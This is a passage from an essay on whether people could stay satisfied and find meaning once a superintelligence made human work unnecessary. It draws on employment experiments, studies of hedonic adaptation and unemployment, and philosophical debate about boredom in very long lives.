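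Retired people can also be useful by looking after grandchildren, driving neighbours to hospital or running charity shops. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who are the main carers for their grandchildren are often more stressed, so being needed isn't always good for them. A superintelligence could take over when the work became too much, which might leave grandparents with the amount that does them good. But having this backstop would make their help matter less, as it did at the clinic.

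No group in these studies has lived in a world where human effort isn't needed. A lottery winner who quits her job still lives in a society that needs nurses and bus drivers, and she could become one. An heir who spends his days painting could stop to care for his sick mother, and she would be worse off if he didn't. Even people who do nothing useful usually know that they could be useful. If that knowledge helps them enjoy their leisure, the studies make life after superintelligence look better than it would be.

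Comparisons with unemployed people could also make life without necessary work look worse than it would be. Unemployed people live among people who work, and many of them are poor and want jobs they can't get. A superintelligence could remove the poverty, and the norm that people should work might disappear after a generation or two. People would then be more like an unemployed man who has just retired than like the same man a year earlier. I think this is the best reason to expect that most people could be satisfied with their lives after their work became unnecessary. It is a weaker reason to expect that they would find their lives meaningful, because they could stop feeling ashamed of being useless without becoming useful.

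The studies also provide little evidence about whether people would accept activities that somebody had set aside for them. Retired people mostly find their own activities, such as choirs and allotments, and lottery winners had their jobs before they won. People with state-provided jobs are a closer comparison in this respect, because somebody else decided that they should have something to do.

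## Comparing with people who were given work to do

In the winter of 2019, several hundred refugees in Bangladesh got part-time jobs because researchers wanted to see whether working would make them feel better. Work that exists partly for the sake of the people doing it is the closest thing to a reserved activity that anyone has studied. Governments have also created such work, for unemployed Austrians, for young men in the Great Depression and for citizens of the Gulf States. But much of it was useful, and it also brought wages and a respectable place in society. What we can learn from these cases about activities reserved by a superintelligence depends on how much of the benefit came from being useful, and how much from the money, the status or just having something to do.

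### A job in the Rohingya refugee camps

About 780,000 Rohingya fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in late 2017 and settled in camps in Bangladesh, where they can't legally take formal jobs. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues recruited 745 of them, about 30% of them women. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% scored as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

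The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups for eight weeks. They gave 415 people a job that paid 150 taka (about $1.77) a day for an average of three days a week. Another 165 got 450 taka a week, the same as the workers' average pay, just for answering a short weekly survey. The remaining 165 answered the same survey for 50 taka a week.

The workers' job was to record what their neighbours were doing. Four times a day, they went round their part of the camp with a sheet of pictures of activities such as napping, praying and queuing for rations. They made a tally mark under the right picture for each of fifteen neighbours. This took about two and a half hours per working day. Staff checked the sheets for copying and other mistakes, which were common at first but rare from the third week on.

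The table compares both the workers and the people who got only cash with those who got 50 taka. The numbers are improvements, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Work | Cash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer symptoms of depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Less stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Feeling of control over one's life | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Feeling of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
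| Conversations with other people | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Work improved an index combining all seven about four times as much as cash did, and the effect of cash was too small to distinguish from chance. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. For comparison, a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations.

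Life satisfaction is the main exception. It rose almost as much with cash alone as with the job, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. So the money seems to have been enough to make people rate their lives higher, but they needed the job to feel less depressed. The researchers didn't measure felt meaning directly. The closest they came was asking people how valuable they were to their family and community.

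After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages, including zero. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most turned it down, so about 55% of all the workers preferred a week of unpaid work to being paid for a short survey. Hussam and colleagues give this share as 66% in the abstract of the published article, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it was more than half. Nearly everyone who wanted the extra week then did the work, so they weren't just being polite when they accepted.

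### What the refugees thought the job was for

How far this applies to reserved activities depends on what the workers believed about the tally sheets. The researchers told them that aid organizations wanted to understand refugees' lives in order to provide services, and would benefit from more accurate data. The paper's main text doesn't report whether the workers believed this. If they did, they thought they were helping their community, so the experiment didn't test work that people know to be useless.

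But the workers also knew they had got their jobs by chance, because staff had described all three groups to them and shown them the random number that decided which one they joined. They therefore had some reason to doubt that anyone urgently needed their tally marks, but most still wanted to continue.

Hussam and colleagues found little sign that people felt better because they were helping their community. If that were the reason, the workers should have felt more valuable to their community than the people who got cash. They did, but only slightly, and mostly because they felt more valuable to their own families. This is weak evidence, because the estimates are imprecise and people can value being useful without rating themselves as more valuable.

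Relief from boredom doesn't seem to explain the result either. The refugees who had been most idle before the experiment gained no more from the job than the others. The workers and the cash group also reported spending their time similarly, although people find it hard to remember exactly how they spent a day. A calendar showing the dates of work in advance made no difference, so a predictable schedule probably wasn't the reason.

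Yet actually doing the work seems to have mattered. Workers' wellbeing was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each extra day since their last shift, which we wouldn't expect if people benefited only from being able to say they had a job.

The clearest difference was that men who worked felt more valuable to their families than men who got the same money without working, whose sense of their own value may even have fallen. Women felt slightly more valuable whether they got the job or only the money. The money alone doesn't explain the job's extra benefit, though having earned it might. The researchers add that working for an aid organization may have given people a kind of status that the survey questions didn't measure.

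This is a reason to doubt that reserved activities would work as well as the refugees' job. If a superintelligence provided for every family, a father couldn't become more valuable to his children by bringing home a wage. He might still impress them by doing something difficult, but their food wouldn't depend on it.

The refugees had also lost their homes, and many had lost relatives. They had little money and few ways to spend their time. Rich people with many hobbies might gain much less from a job counting how many neighbours are napping.

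### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

From October 2020 to March 2024, Austria's public employment service guaranteed a job to everyone in the municipality of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The municipality now includes Marienthal, where Jahoda studied unemployment in the 1930s. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

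The researchers sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and decided at random who would start first and who would start four months later. Once the early group had been working for three or four months, they compared the two groups. The early group had higher incomes and more financial security. They also reported more of the other benefits that Jahoda thought work provided, including structured days, regular activity and a sense of collective purpose. These gains largely persisted in later years.

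The questions about purpose were close to asking people whether they felt useful. Kasy and Lehner list them in a 2023 appendix. Participants rated how much they agreed that they often felt a valuable part of society, and that they rarely felt they made a meaningful contribution to it. So a job that the state creates for someone can make them feel useful.

Most of these jobs were useful. Apart from subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, the same appendix lists 39 jobs the programme had created by November 2022, including thirteen for carpenters, seven for tailors and six for gardeners. The programme fitted the jobs to people's health and abilities, and Kasy and Lehner say in a 2022 presentation that participants thought up some of the projects themselves. A woman who renovates a building under such a scheme may know that the scheme exists to employ her, but she can also see that the building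 needed renovating and that nobody else was about to do it.

Participants could also decline a job without penalty and keep claiming unemployment benefits, but nobody who completed the preparatory training turned one down. One participant, a sixty-year-old man, had previously sent more than 600 job applications in three years. For people like him, the alternative to taking the job was more rejection, not a life of leisure that everyone around them approved of.

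Unlike the Rohingya experiment, the programme had no group that got the money without the job. Participants earned at least the minimum wage for their type of work, which was more than they got from benefits, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the extra income.

About a month before they were due to start their jobs, people in the programme already reported somewhat higher wellbeing, social status and social inclusion than similar unemployed people in other towns. They hadn't yet made or repaired anything in those jobs, so the work can't explain the difference. They may have been looking forward to the wage, or just relieved that somebody had a place for them. However, most of the programme's benefits appeared only once people started work.

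### Relief work and government jobs

The Civilian Conservation Corps was an American programme that employed jobless young men during the Great Depression to plant trees, fight forest fires and build trails. Chan and colleagues describe a study by the economist Anna Aizer and others, which found that taking part made the men live about a year longer and earn 4.6% more over their lifetimes. In the short run, it had no effect on their wages or on how likely they were to work, so an evaluation soon after they left would have missed the benefit. The same study included an experiment with Job Corps, a more recent programme for disadvantaged young people, and found similar results.

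The men in the Conservation Corps also grew taller, probably because of regular meals rather than the work itself. The camps provided food and medical care to men who often came from poor families, which may also explain why they lived longer. The men sent most of their pay home, which must have made some of them proud. The Corps shows that a state can create useful work that does people good, but the study measured lifespan and earnings, not whether the men found the work meaningful.

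Jobs for citizens of the Gulf States are a closer comparison to work in a world of plenty. In 2001, most of these countries employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. According to Chan and colleagues, public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. Many young people would rather wait unemployed for a government job than take a private-sector one.

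People have preferred government jobs because they paid better, lasted longer and demanded less work, reasons that have little to do with being needed. Some of these jobs, such as teaching and policing, are clearly useful, while others exist mainly to share out oil money, and the comparison doesn't separate them. Everyone compared has a job, so the comparison also can't show that an unnecessary job is better than none. But it counts against the idea that people always resent work provided for their benefit, since they will seek such work if the terms are good enough.

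Workers may see a use for their jobs that outsiders miss. Hussam and colleagues cite research in which 94% of people in jobs that sociologists had considered useless or alienating said their work was meaningful. A clerk who stamps forms may know that a form without a stamp would delay somebody's pension. If a superintelligence paid the pension automatically, the clerk would need another reason to value stamping forms.

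The Gulf States also show a risk of depending on others to provide work. After oil prices fell sharply in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, which many were reluctant to accept. The governments also cut subsidies and often responded to protests with repression. People who relied on a superintelligence for their occupation would have a similar problem if it decided to stop providing one.

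### Work that visibly comes to nothing

None of these programmes gave people work they knew was pointless. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Drazen Prelec did so in *Man's Search for Meaning: The Case of Legos* (2008). They paid 40 male Harvard students $2.00 for the first small Lego robot they built and eleven cents less for each one after that. Half of the students had their finished robots left on the desk in front of them. For the other half, an experimenter took each robot apart while the student built the next one, then handed the pieces back to him. The first group built an average of 10.6 robots before stopping, and the second built 7.2.

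All the students knew that the experimenter would take the robots apart before the next person arrived, so the robots left in a row on the desk were no more useful than those taken apart in front of the students. The experiment therefore shows that people work less when they watch somebody destroy the result, not that they work harder when their work is useful.

In another experiment in the same paper, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for pairs of letters on sheets of paper, again for falling pay. When the experimenter looked over each finished sheet and filed it, students completed about nine sheets on average. When the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking, they completed 6.8, almost as few as the 6.3 they completed when the sheets went straight into a shredder.

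This result is more hopeful for reserved activities than it may seem, because attention is easy to provide. A man who carves a chair nobody needs might keep carving if his neighbours came to look at it, but he might well stop if a machine made a better one beside him while he was still sanding the legs.

These experiments lasted less than an afternoon and measured how much work people would do for small payments, not whether they found it meaningful. Someone may also stop early because she feels foolish, then forget about it within hours.

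In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through a website for small online jobs to mark objects in medical images. They told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, gave another no explanation, and told a third that nobody would keep their answers. People who thought they were helping researchers were more likely to take the job and marked more images than those who got no explanation. People who thought their answers would be thrown away marked as many images as those who got no explanation, but less carefully.

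The workers did the same task for the same pay, so neither the task nor the pay can explain the differences. This is good evidence that people respond to whether their work is useful. But most of those who knew their answers were worthless still did the job, which suggests that they worked mainly for the money. A superintelligence that provided everything for free would take away that motive too.

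People also seem to look for excuses to be busy. In *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness* (2010), Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang had students fill in a questionnaire. The students could hand it in nearby and wait for about fifteen minutes, or walk to a more distant place and back, and they got a sweet either way. When both places offered the same sweets, only about a third chose to walk. When the places offered different sweets, more than half did, although both kinds were about equally popular. Those who walked felt better afterwards than those who waited, even when the researchers gave them no choice.

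The students seem to have wanted to be busy but needed a reason, and even a very poor one was enough. People might need only a weak reason to start a reserved activity, too. But a reason that persuades someone to take a fifteen-minute walk might not keep them in a career.

### Effort that makes results more valuable

Effort can also make people value what they produce. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Ariely named this the "IKEA effect" in a 2012 paper, after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. People who had put together a plain storage box offered an average of $0.78 to keep it, while people who had only inspected an identical finished box offered $0.48. In another experiment, people who folded paper cranes and frogs would pay nearly as much for their own as others would pay for an expert's, though others thought the amateurs' versions were almost worthless.

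Nobody needed the paper frogs, and an expert could have folded better ones. So people can value their own inferior work without believing that anyone else needs it, which counts against Yudkowsky's argument. But this effect disappeared when people took apart what they had built or failed to finish it, so someone who keeps failing at a hard task may not experience it at all.

Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola describe a wider pattern in *The Effort Paradox* (2018). People usually choose the easier of two ways to get the same thing. Yet they value things more when they have worked hard for them, and sometimes choose an activity because it is hard, as mountaineers do. A paper from Inzlicht's research group, *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning* (2025), reports that people find tasks more meaningful when they put more effort into them.

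This supports Frey's worry about convenience, since people might find a hard task more meaningful than an easy one once they had started, but still choose the easy one every day. They may also value the hard task more partly because they need to justify the effort they have already made. A woman who has spent a year on a tapestry has a strong motive to decide that it was worth the time. Her satisfaction could still be real, but it would be weak evidence that she had spent the year well.

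### Going back to unaided work

People who take up a reserved activity would have to do without help they were used to. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues studied what happens when people lose such help, in *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (2025). In four online experiments, more than 3,500 people did a task such as writing an email or a performance review, with or without an AI, and then did a different task.

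People did better work on the first task when they used AI. But when they moved on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. People who had worked without AI throughout showed little change. The improvement in quality didn't carry over to the unaided task, though the AI users felt more in control once they were working alone.

If AI help makes ordinary effort feel dull afterwards, people who relied on a superintelligence for everything else might find reserved activities duller than we would. The refugees and the Austrian carpenters didn't have this problem, because they had never had a machine to do their work for them. But few people write performance reviews for pleasure, and the effect may not extend to activities people choose for themselves. Someone who drives to work all week can still enjoy a long walk on Sunday, partly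 because she chose it and partly because she doesn't need to get anywhere.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, describes a smaller experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Those who wrote without help felt most strongly that the essay was their own, and those who used ChatGPT felt it least. Feeling that an essay is yours isn't the same as finding it meaningful, but it is hard to be proud of an essay you don't think you wrote.

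Both experiments involved AI that people could use for short writing tasks, and both ended soon after the help did. We can't infer from them how people would feel about giving up help for a year with something they cared about.

### Useful or only occupied

The work that helped people most required real effort and had a believable purpose, and someone checked or used the results. It also brought in money that people could feel they had earned. A superintelligence could easily reserve difficult activities that other people take an interest in. Giving those activities a believable purpose without leaving some real need unmet would be harder, and it couldn't restore the pride of supporting a family unless it let families depend on their own work.

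No study here fully separates the effect of being useful from the effect of being occupied. The Rohingya experiment shows that work can improve mental health more than money can, but everyone who worked heard the same explanation of what the work was for. Chandler and Kapelner varied the purpose of the work, but they measured how much people did and how carefully, not how they felt. Hsee and his colleagues measured how people felt, but only after a short walk.

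A better test would combine these methods. Researchers could give several groups the same job and pay for two months, and tell only some of them that aid organizations would use the results. They could tell another group that nobody would read their sheets. The most informative group for the question about superintelligence would be told that a machine had already counted all the neighbours more accurately, but that the job was still theirs if they wanted it. At the end, the researchers could offer everyone 200 taka to stop.

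## Estimating whether the satisfaction would last

We can't learn how people would feel about a reserved activity after twenty years from two months of tallying neighbours or an hour of building Lego robots. A nurse might love working at the settlement's clinic in her first year and find it dull by her tenth. Or she might start out miserable because nobody really needs her, and later hardly think about it. Both would be hedonic adaptation, in which a change affects how people feel less and less as they get used to it.

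In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared life to a "hedonic treadmill", on which people keep chasing better circumstances without getting any happier. If Brickman and Campbell were right, neither the loss of useful work that worries Yudkowsky nor the replacements Bostrom hopes for would affect people's happiness as much as either writer expects.

### A model of getting used to things

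A small model makes the idea more precise. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any data. Let x stand for how good someone's circumstances are, and let a be her reference level, the circumstances she is used to. Then:

felt satisfaction = x − a

next period's a = a + k(x − a)

The reference level, a, moves towards x by a share k of the gap each period. Suppose k is 0.5 and a woman starts with both x and a at 0. The table shows what she feels if x jumps by 10, if it drops by 10, and if it rises by 2 every period.

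| Period | Gain of 10 | Loss of 10 | Rise of 2 every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 3.75 |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the last column, she gets used to half of what she feels each period, while the improvement adds another 2. Her felt satisfaction settles where the two cancel out, which is at g/k if x rises by g each period, or 2/0.5 = 4 here. She has to keep improving to stay at that level.

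People would adapt to both the losses and the gains from the settlement. A man who loses a job in which people needed him barely feels the loss by the eighth period, but perfect health, free food and new challenges lose their effect just as quickly. Anyone who relies on adaptation to dismiss the fear of being useless has to accept that the pleasures of utopia would fade too. The superintelligence couldn't prevent this by handing out improvements slowly. Spreading a gain of 10 over ten periods keeps people pleased for longer, but the satisfaction they feel still adds up to 20, the same as if they received the gain all at once.

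Unlike free food, the boat race gives a builder something to get better at. If her boats improve by 2 points a year, her satisfaction settles at 4. Once she has learned nearly everything she can, it falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5, although her boats are better than ever. If her boats later get worse by a point a year as she ages, her satisfaction settles at −2, and an unskilled beginner may enjoy the race more than she does. Real learning usually slows down before it stops, so the drop would be more gradual.

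Racers who care only about their place are worse off, because one boat can move up only if another moves down. The average place therefore never improves, however good the boats get. The settlers could keep skill from levelling off as soon by changing the rules every ten years, for example to require a different kind of hull, so that everyone had something to learn again.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

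The best-known test of adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 22 people from the same areas who hadn't won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also got less pleasure than the comparison group from ordinary things like eating breakfast or hearing a joke.

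The accident victims in the study were clearly less happy than the other two groups, although people often cite it as proof that we get used to anything. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on wellbeing, traces the misreading to an influential 1984 review, which implied that all three groups were about equally happy. The chapter also notes that the groups were small, that nobody repeated the study, and that the researchers questioned people only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone had changed. The accident victims might have been unusually happy before their accidents, since outgoing people may take more physical risks.

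The chapter also describes the prizes as too modest, which seems to be wrong. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) puts the average at $1.18 million in 2011 dollars. The problem is that there were only 22 winners. The paper's figures imply that the winners were about 0.17 standard deviations happier than the comparison group, but the true difference could plausibly have been anything from −0.4 to +0.7, a range that includes both no effect and quite a large one.

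### Swedish winners years later

Lindqvist and colleagues did a much better study. In 2016 they surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draw. As in the research on Swedish winners' earnings, luck alone determined who won a lot and who won little or nothing. The survey's cover letter didn't mention lotteries, and the researchers published their analysis plan before they saw any answers.

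Each $100,000 of winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is small, but it didn't fade. Among people who had won at least eleven years earlier, the estimate was 0.058, whereas complete adaptation would have brought it close to zero.

The results for happiness and mental health were weaker, at 0.016 and 0.013 standard deviations, and either could be due to chance. The mental health questions asked how often people had recently felt various good and bad emotions, so they come closer to daily feeling than the life satisfaction question does. Brickman's study asked about happiness, and after adjusting for the size of the prizes, its result was almost the same as the Swedish one. His result may be roughly right about how winners feel, and wrong only if applied to how they judge their lives.

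Satisfaction with their finances seems to explain most of the winners' gain. They spent the money slowly, so many were still spending it when they were surveyed. This makes the study weaker evidence than it looks that a superintelligence's gifts would keep people satisfied. A winner can compare herself with neighbours who didn't win, or with the life she would have had. If everyone in the settlement has everything, nobody is better off than their neighbours, and after a few decades few people may remember worrying about money.

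The researchers also surveyed each player only once, so they couldn't track how anyone's feelings changed after the draw. The winners may have been ecstatic for a month and then lost most of that happiness, but the study fairly convincingly rules out that they lost all of it.

### Changes that fade and changes that don't

Panel studies question the same people year after year, so they can follow the whole course of a change. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues used a German panel from 1984 to 2003, with more than 130,000 yearly answers from people aged 16 to 60. They compared people's life satisfaction in each year before and after an event with the same people's satisfaction at other times. A five-year marriage should add as much satisfaction as a five-month one if people don't adapt to marriage at all, and nothing if they adapt completely.

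The study covered six events. For marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, the results were consistent with complete adaptation within about five years. Unemployment was the exception, especially among men, who were still about as dissatisfied after years without work as at the start.

A result consistent with complete adaptation doesn't prove it. Only 123 men in the analysis lost their wives, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate lasting effect. According to Replication Index, the benefits of having a partner do last. That could be true even if getting married has no lasting effect, because couples often live together for years before the wedding, so marriage may change little about their daily lives.

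People got over being laid off but not being unemployed. A layoff is a past event, and someone who finds another job in March may have stopped thinking about it by the following spring. Unemployment continues every day until the person finds work.

Going back to baseline needn't be gloomy. Zero in the model means that someone feels as she normally does, and most people in rich countries normally feel fairly satisfied. In the German panel, about three in ten people rated their lives 8 out of 10, the most common answer.

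Replication Index reports that people's satisfaction stays low while they are unemployed, and recovers when they find work without rising above its old level. This also contradicts the model. If people had got used to having no job, their reference level would have fallen, and getting a job again would have felt wonderful for a while. Chan and colleagues report that the harm grows the longer unemployment lasts.

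Yearly surveys could miss an early dip and recovery, so Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, surveyed Germans every month, starting when they had jobs but were at high risk of losing them. Among those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or plant closures, life satisfaction fell between the last month of work and the first month without it, and then stayed down. Their mood and measures of eudaimonic wellbeing, which include felt meaning, didn't change straight away.

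That last result is one of the few pieces of evidence about how losing a job affects meaning over time. It suggests that people don't lose their sense of purpose as soon as the job ends. But these people had known for a while that they might lose their jobs, so some of the loss of purpose may have come before the job ended. Most of them could also expect to find another job. A nurse who knew that nobody would ever need her again might react very differently, and several months is too short a period to show how she would feel for the rest of her life.

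People don't seem to adapt fully to disability either. Replication Index describes a 2007 study in which Richard Lucas used large German and British panels and found that life satisfaction dropped when people became disabled and recovered little afterwards. Many of these people were old and may have kept getting sicker while he looked for signs of adaptation.

Better housing can be worth having even after its effect on overall satisfaction fades. In a randomized experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families in cardboard and tin shacks received prefabricated houses. They became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months. Germans who moved house also remained happier with their homes for years, while their overall life satisfaction hardly changed.

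Replication Index argues that people stop thinking about their homes unless somebody asks, and that when they judge their lives as a whole, they think of their relationships, work and health. It distinguishes this fading of attention and emotion from rising aspirations, where people get a better house or salary and then want one better still. The model treats the two as one, but they need different remedies. A settler whose aspirations keep rising needs to stop comparing, while one who has just stopped noticing her good health might enjoy it again after a bad cold, if the superintelligence still allowed people to catch colds.

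The model can allow for incomplete adaptation if the reference level moves towards a fraction of x instead of all of it. If the fraction is 60%, a gain of 10 fades to 4 and stays there. The fraction seems to be close to 100% for a new house, at least for overall life satisfaction. It is lower for a lottery prize and may be close to zero for unemployment.

A plausible reason for the difference is that people adapt when they stop wanting things to be otherwise, or stop noticing. An unemployed man of forty usually still wants a job, and he remembers this whenever a bill arrives or a stranger asks what he does. If so, how quickly the settlement's nurses got used to not being needed would depend partly on how often something reminded them. They would probably adapt more slowly than the boat builders, who may go months without thinking about it, because the superintelligence cures fatal illnesses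 next door to the nurses every week.

The fact that people struggle to adapt to unemployment doesn't show that nobody could adapt to being unnecessary. In the German data that Replication Index analyses, most of the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction comes from dissatisfaction with income, which a benevolent superintelligence could prevent. Unemployed Germans' life satisfaction also recovered when they reached retirement age, though they had not become any more useful. People may therefore be failing to adapt to poverty and shame, which usually accompany unemployment but don't have to accompany being unnecessary.

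### Whether job loss leaves a scar

Some researchers think unemployment lowers life satisfaction even after people go back to work, an effect they call scarring. If they are right, people who lose useful work to AI might not recover completely even if they later find something just as good.

*Subjective Well-Being Scarring Through Unemployment* (Eberl, Collischon and Wolbring, 2022) finds that people in the German panel were still less satisfied five years after starting new jobs than they had been before losing their old ones. This included people who had been out of work only briefly, though the effect came mainly from those who had been unemployed repeatedly. *The scarring effect of unemployment on psychological well-being across Europe* compares many countries and finds that each six months of past unemployment predicts lower life satisfaction after the age of 50. It doesn't find a lasting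 effect on depression after accounting for people's individual characteristics.

Other researchers dispute that unemployment leaves lasting scars. Replication Index cites a 2014 study with better controls that found none, and suggests that any remaining scars are small and reflect lost income. *Unemployment has a lasting negative effect on mental health* (2022), a summary from Eberl's university, FAU, mentions that a comparable American study also found no lasting effect.

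It is hard to tell whether past unemployment itself makes people less satisfied, partly because people who lose their jobs often get worse ones afterwards. A man who used to run a workshop and now stacks shelves has a reason to be less satisfied apart from any lasting effect of having been unemployed. People who become unemployed repeatedly may also be ill, or live in places where every employer is struggling. I doubt that this dispute matters much for the settlement. The scars, if they are real, come mainly from losing one job after another, and a superintelligence that looked after people reliably wouldn't put anyone through that, though one that kept reserving activities and then taking them back might.

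### Lives of a thousand years

All of this evidence comes from ordinary lifetimes, but the superintelligence in the settlement prevents or cures every illness that could kill, so its people might live for centuries. In the model, the longer they live, the less satisfaction they can average per year. Felt satisfaction over a whole life equals the total rise in the reference level divided by k. If circumstances can range only from 0 to 100 and k is 0.5, the total can't be more than 200. That is an average of at most 4 a year over fifty years, or 0.2 a year over a thousand.

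The philosopher Bernard Williams reached a similar conclusion without calculating anything. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from another play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, took an elixir that kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. By then she is bored and indifferent to everything, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams doesn't think Elina was just unlucky. He argues that people have a reason to go on living because of what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book. Wanting to eat well for as long as you're alive doesn't give you a reason to stay alive. If Elina keeps the same character, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to a person with that character, and will run out of categorical desires. If her character keeps changing, new things will matter to her, but Williams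 asks why she should look forward now to the life of someone who will share so little with her.

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He accepts that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A man who climbs a mountain only to prove that he can has no reason to do it again. But other pleasures are repeatable, such as good food, sex, music and, for some people, prayer. Nobody would want to eat the same meal forever, but someone who spaced these pleasures out and mixed them with others might never tire of them. Fischer also thinks Williams asks too much of immortality. Ordinary lives contain a lot of boredom, and people still want to live them. A woman may also want very different things at sixty than she did at fifteen, without having been wrong at either age to care about herself at the other.

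The model supports half of Fischer's reply. With k at 0.5, someone who eats a feast worth 10 every day gets less than 0.1 from it by the eighth day. If she eats it only every eighth day, her reference level falls almost to zero in between, and the second feast is worth 9.96. But in the model, each feast is also followed by a few days of feeling below normal, which cancel out the gain. This seems wrong for many pleasures. Few people feel worse on Wednesday because they heard a good concert on Tuesday. If Fischer's pleasures don't make ordinary days feel flat, the limit of 200 doesn't apply to them.

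Fischer's reply works well for the boat race, which happens once a year with different weather and rivals each time. It works less well for anyone who wants to be the first to map a cave. It also seems better suited to daily feeling than to felt meaning. Someone might enjoy her nine-hundredth summer of sailing as much as her tenth and still see no reason to have another. Fischer could say that enjoying it is reason enough, and he might be right, but nobody has lived long enough to check.

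In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an early essay that he has since replaced with a longer series, Yudkowsky argues that people could keep finding new problems forever if they became more intelligent. Working out how to solve a Rubik's Cube for the first time is more fun than solving another scrambled cube afterwards. A more intelligent mind would get bored sooner, because it would recognize a four-dimensional version as the same problem, but it could also understand problems that people can't. Humans tire quickly of puzzles that would keep an ape busy for years, and they have far more puzzles to choose from. Yudkowsky infers that the supply of interesting problems grows much faster than intelligence does.

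In the model's terms, he proposes to keep g above zero forever. He admits he can't prove this is possible. The step from apes to humans is a single example, and a vast number of solvable problems might include only a few that feel different from one another. He also says abstract problems wouldn't be enough unless people cared about them, so he would redesign emotions to reward progress on each part of a problem. He concedes that caring about such problems would be arbitrary, but thinks our liking for fat and sugar is no less arbitrary.

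Williams would answer that a woman who grew intelligent enough to find four-dimensional puzzles boring, and gained new emotions as well, would have escaped Elina's boredom by becoming someone else. This objection may be less serious if the change is slow. A person's mind changes enormously between the ages of five and twenty-five, but slowly enough that most adults think of the child as themselves. Yudkowsky also wants people to grow gradually, so he could claim that his future people would be no worse off than a child who grows up.

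A review of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Bayesian Investor reports that Bostrom spends many pages on whether very long lives would use up what is interesting. The reviewer was left unsure what kind of interestingness he valued. He expects that if he lived for millions of years, his feelings about needing a purpose would change a great deal. This is a sensible reason not to trust anyone's prediction of how people would feel in the year 3000, including that they would be bored.

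Yudkowsky's solution isn't available to a settler who refuses to have her mind altered. She can learn only so much about boats, so she would depend on Fischer's repeatable pleasures and on other people. There would be new people to meet as long as the settlers kept having children.

### People who never knew necessary work

Those children might feel quite differently about being unnecessary. In the model, a nurse who becomes unnecessary starts with a reference level far above her circumstances and adapts by bringing it down, perhaps over thirty years. Her granddaughter, who has never met anyone whose work was necessary, has nothing to adapt to because her reference level matches her circumstances from the start.

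The two kinds of change are easy to confuse. Suppose that settlers who remember necessary work rate their lives a point lower than settlers who don't, and that their ratings never improve. If all ten thousand settlers remember it at the start, and half do after forty years, the average rises by half a point. A researcher who surveyed the settlement at both times might report that people were adapting, when the average had risen only because a smaller share of settlers remembered necessary work.

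A study of disability suggests that the difference between growing up with something and getting used to it can be large. As Replication Index describes it, Kathleen Bogart (2014) found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who had acquired one. How long someone had been disabled mattered less than whether they were born with the disability, and people who had acquired one decades earlier were still less satisfied. The chapter's explanation is that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while the others have to revise an idea they formed earlier and may never finish.

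The comparison is limited because Bogart compared different people at one time, and those who become disabled later may also have more pain or lose a career. But if people respond similarly to lacking useful work, the first generation might never be fully content without it, however long the superintelligence waited, while their grandchildren wouldn't understand why anyone missed it. The Bayesian Investor reviewer, who thinks present values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions, similarly compares us to someone in 1800 trying to imagine a society in which children and old people don't work.

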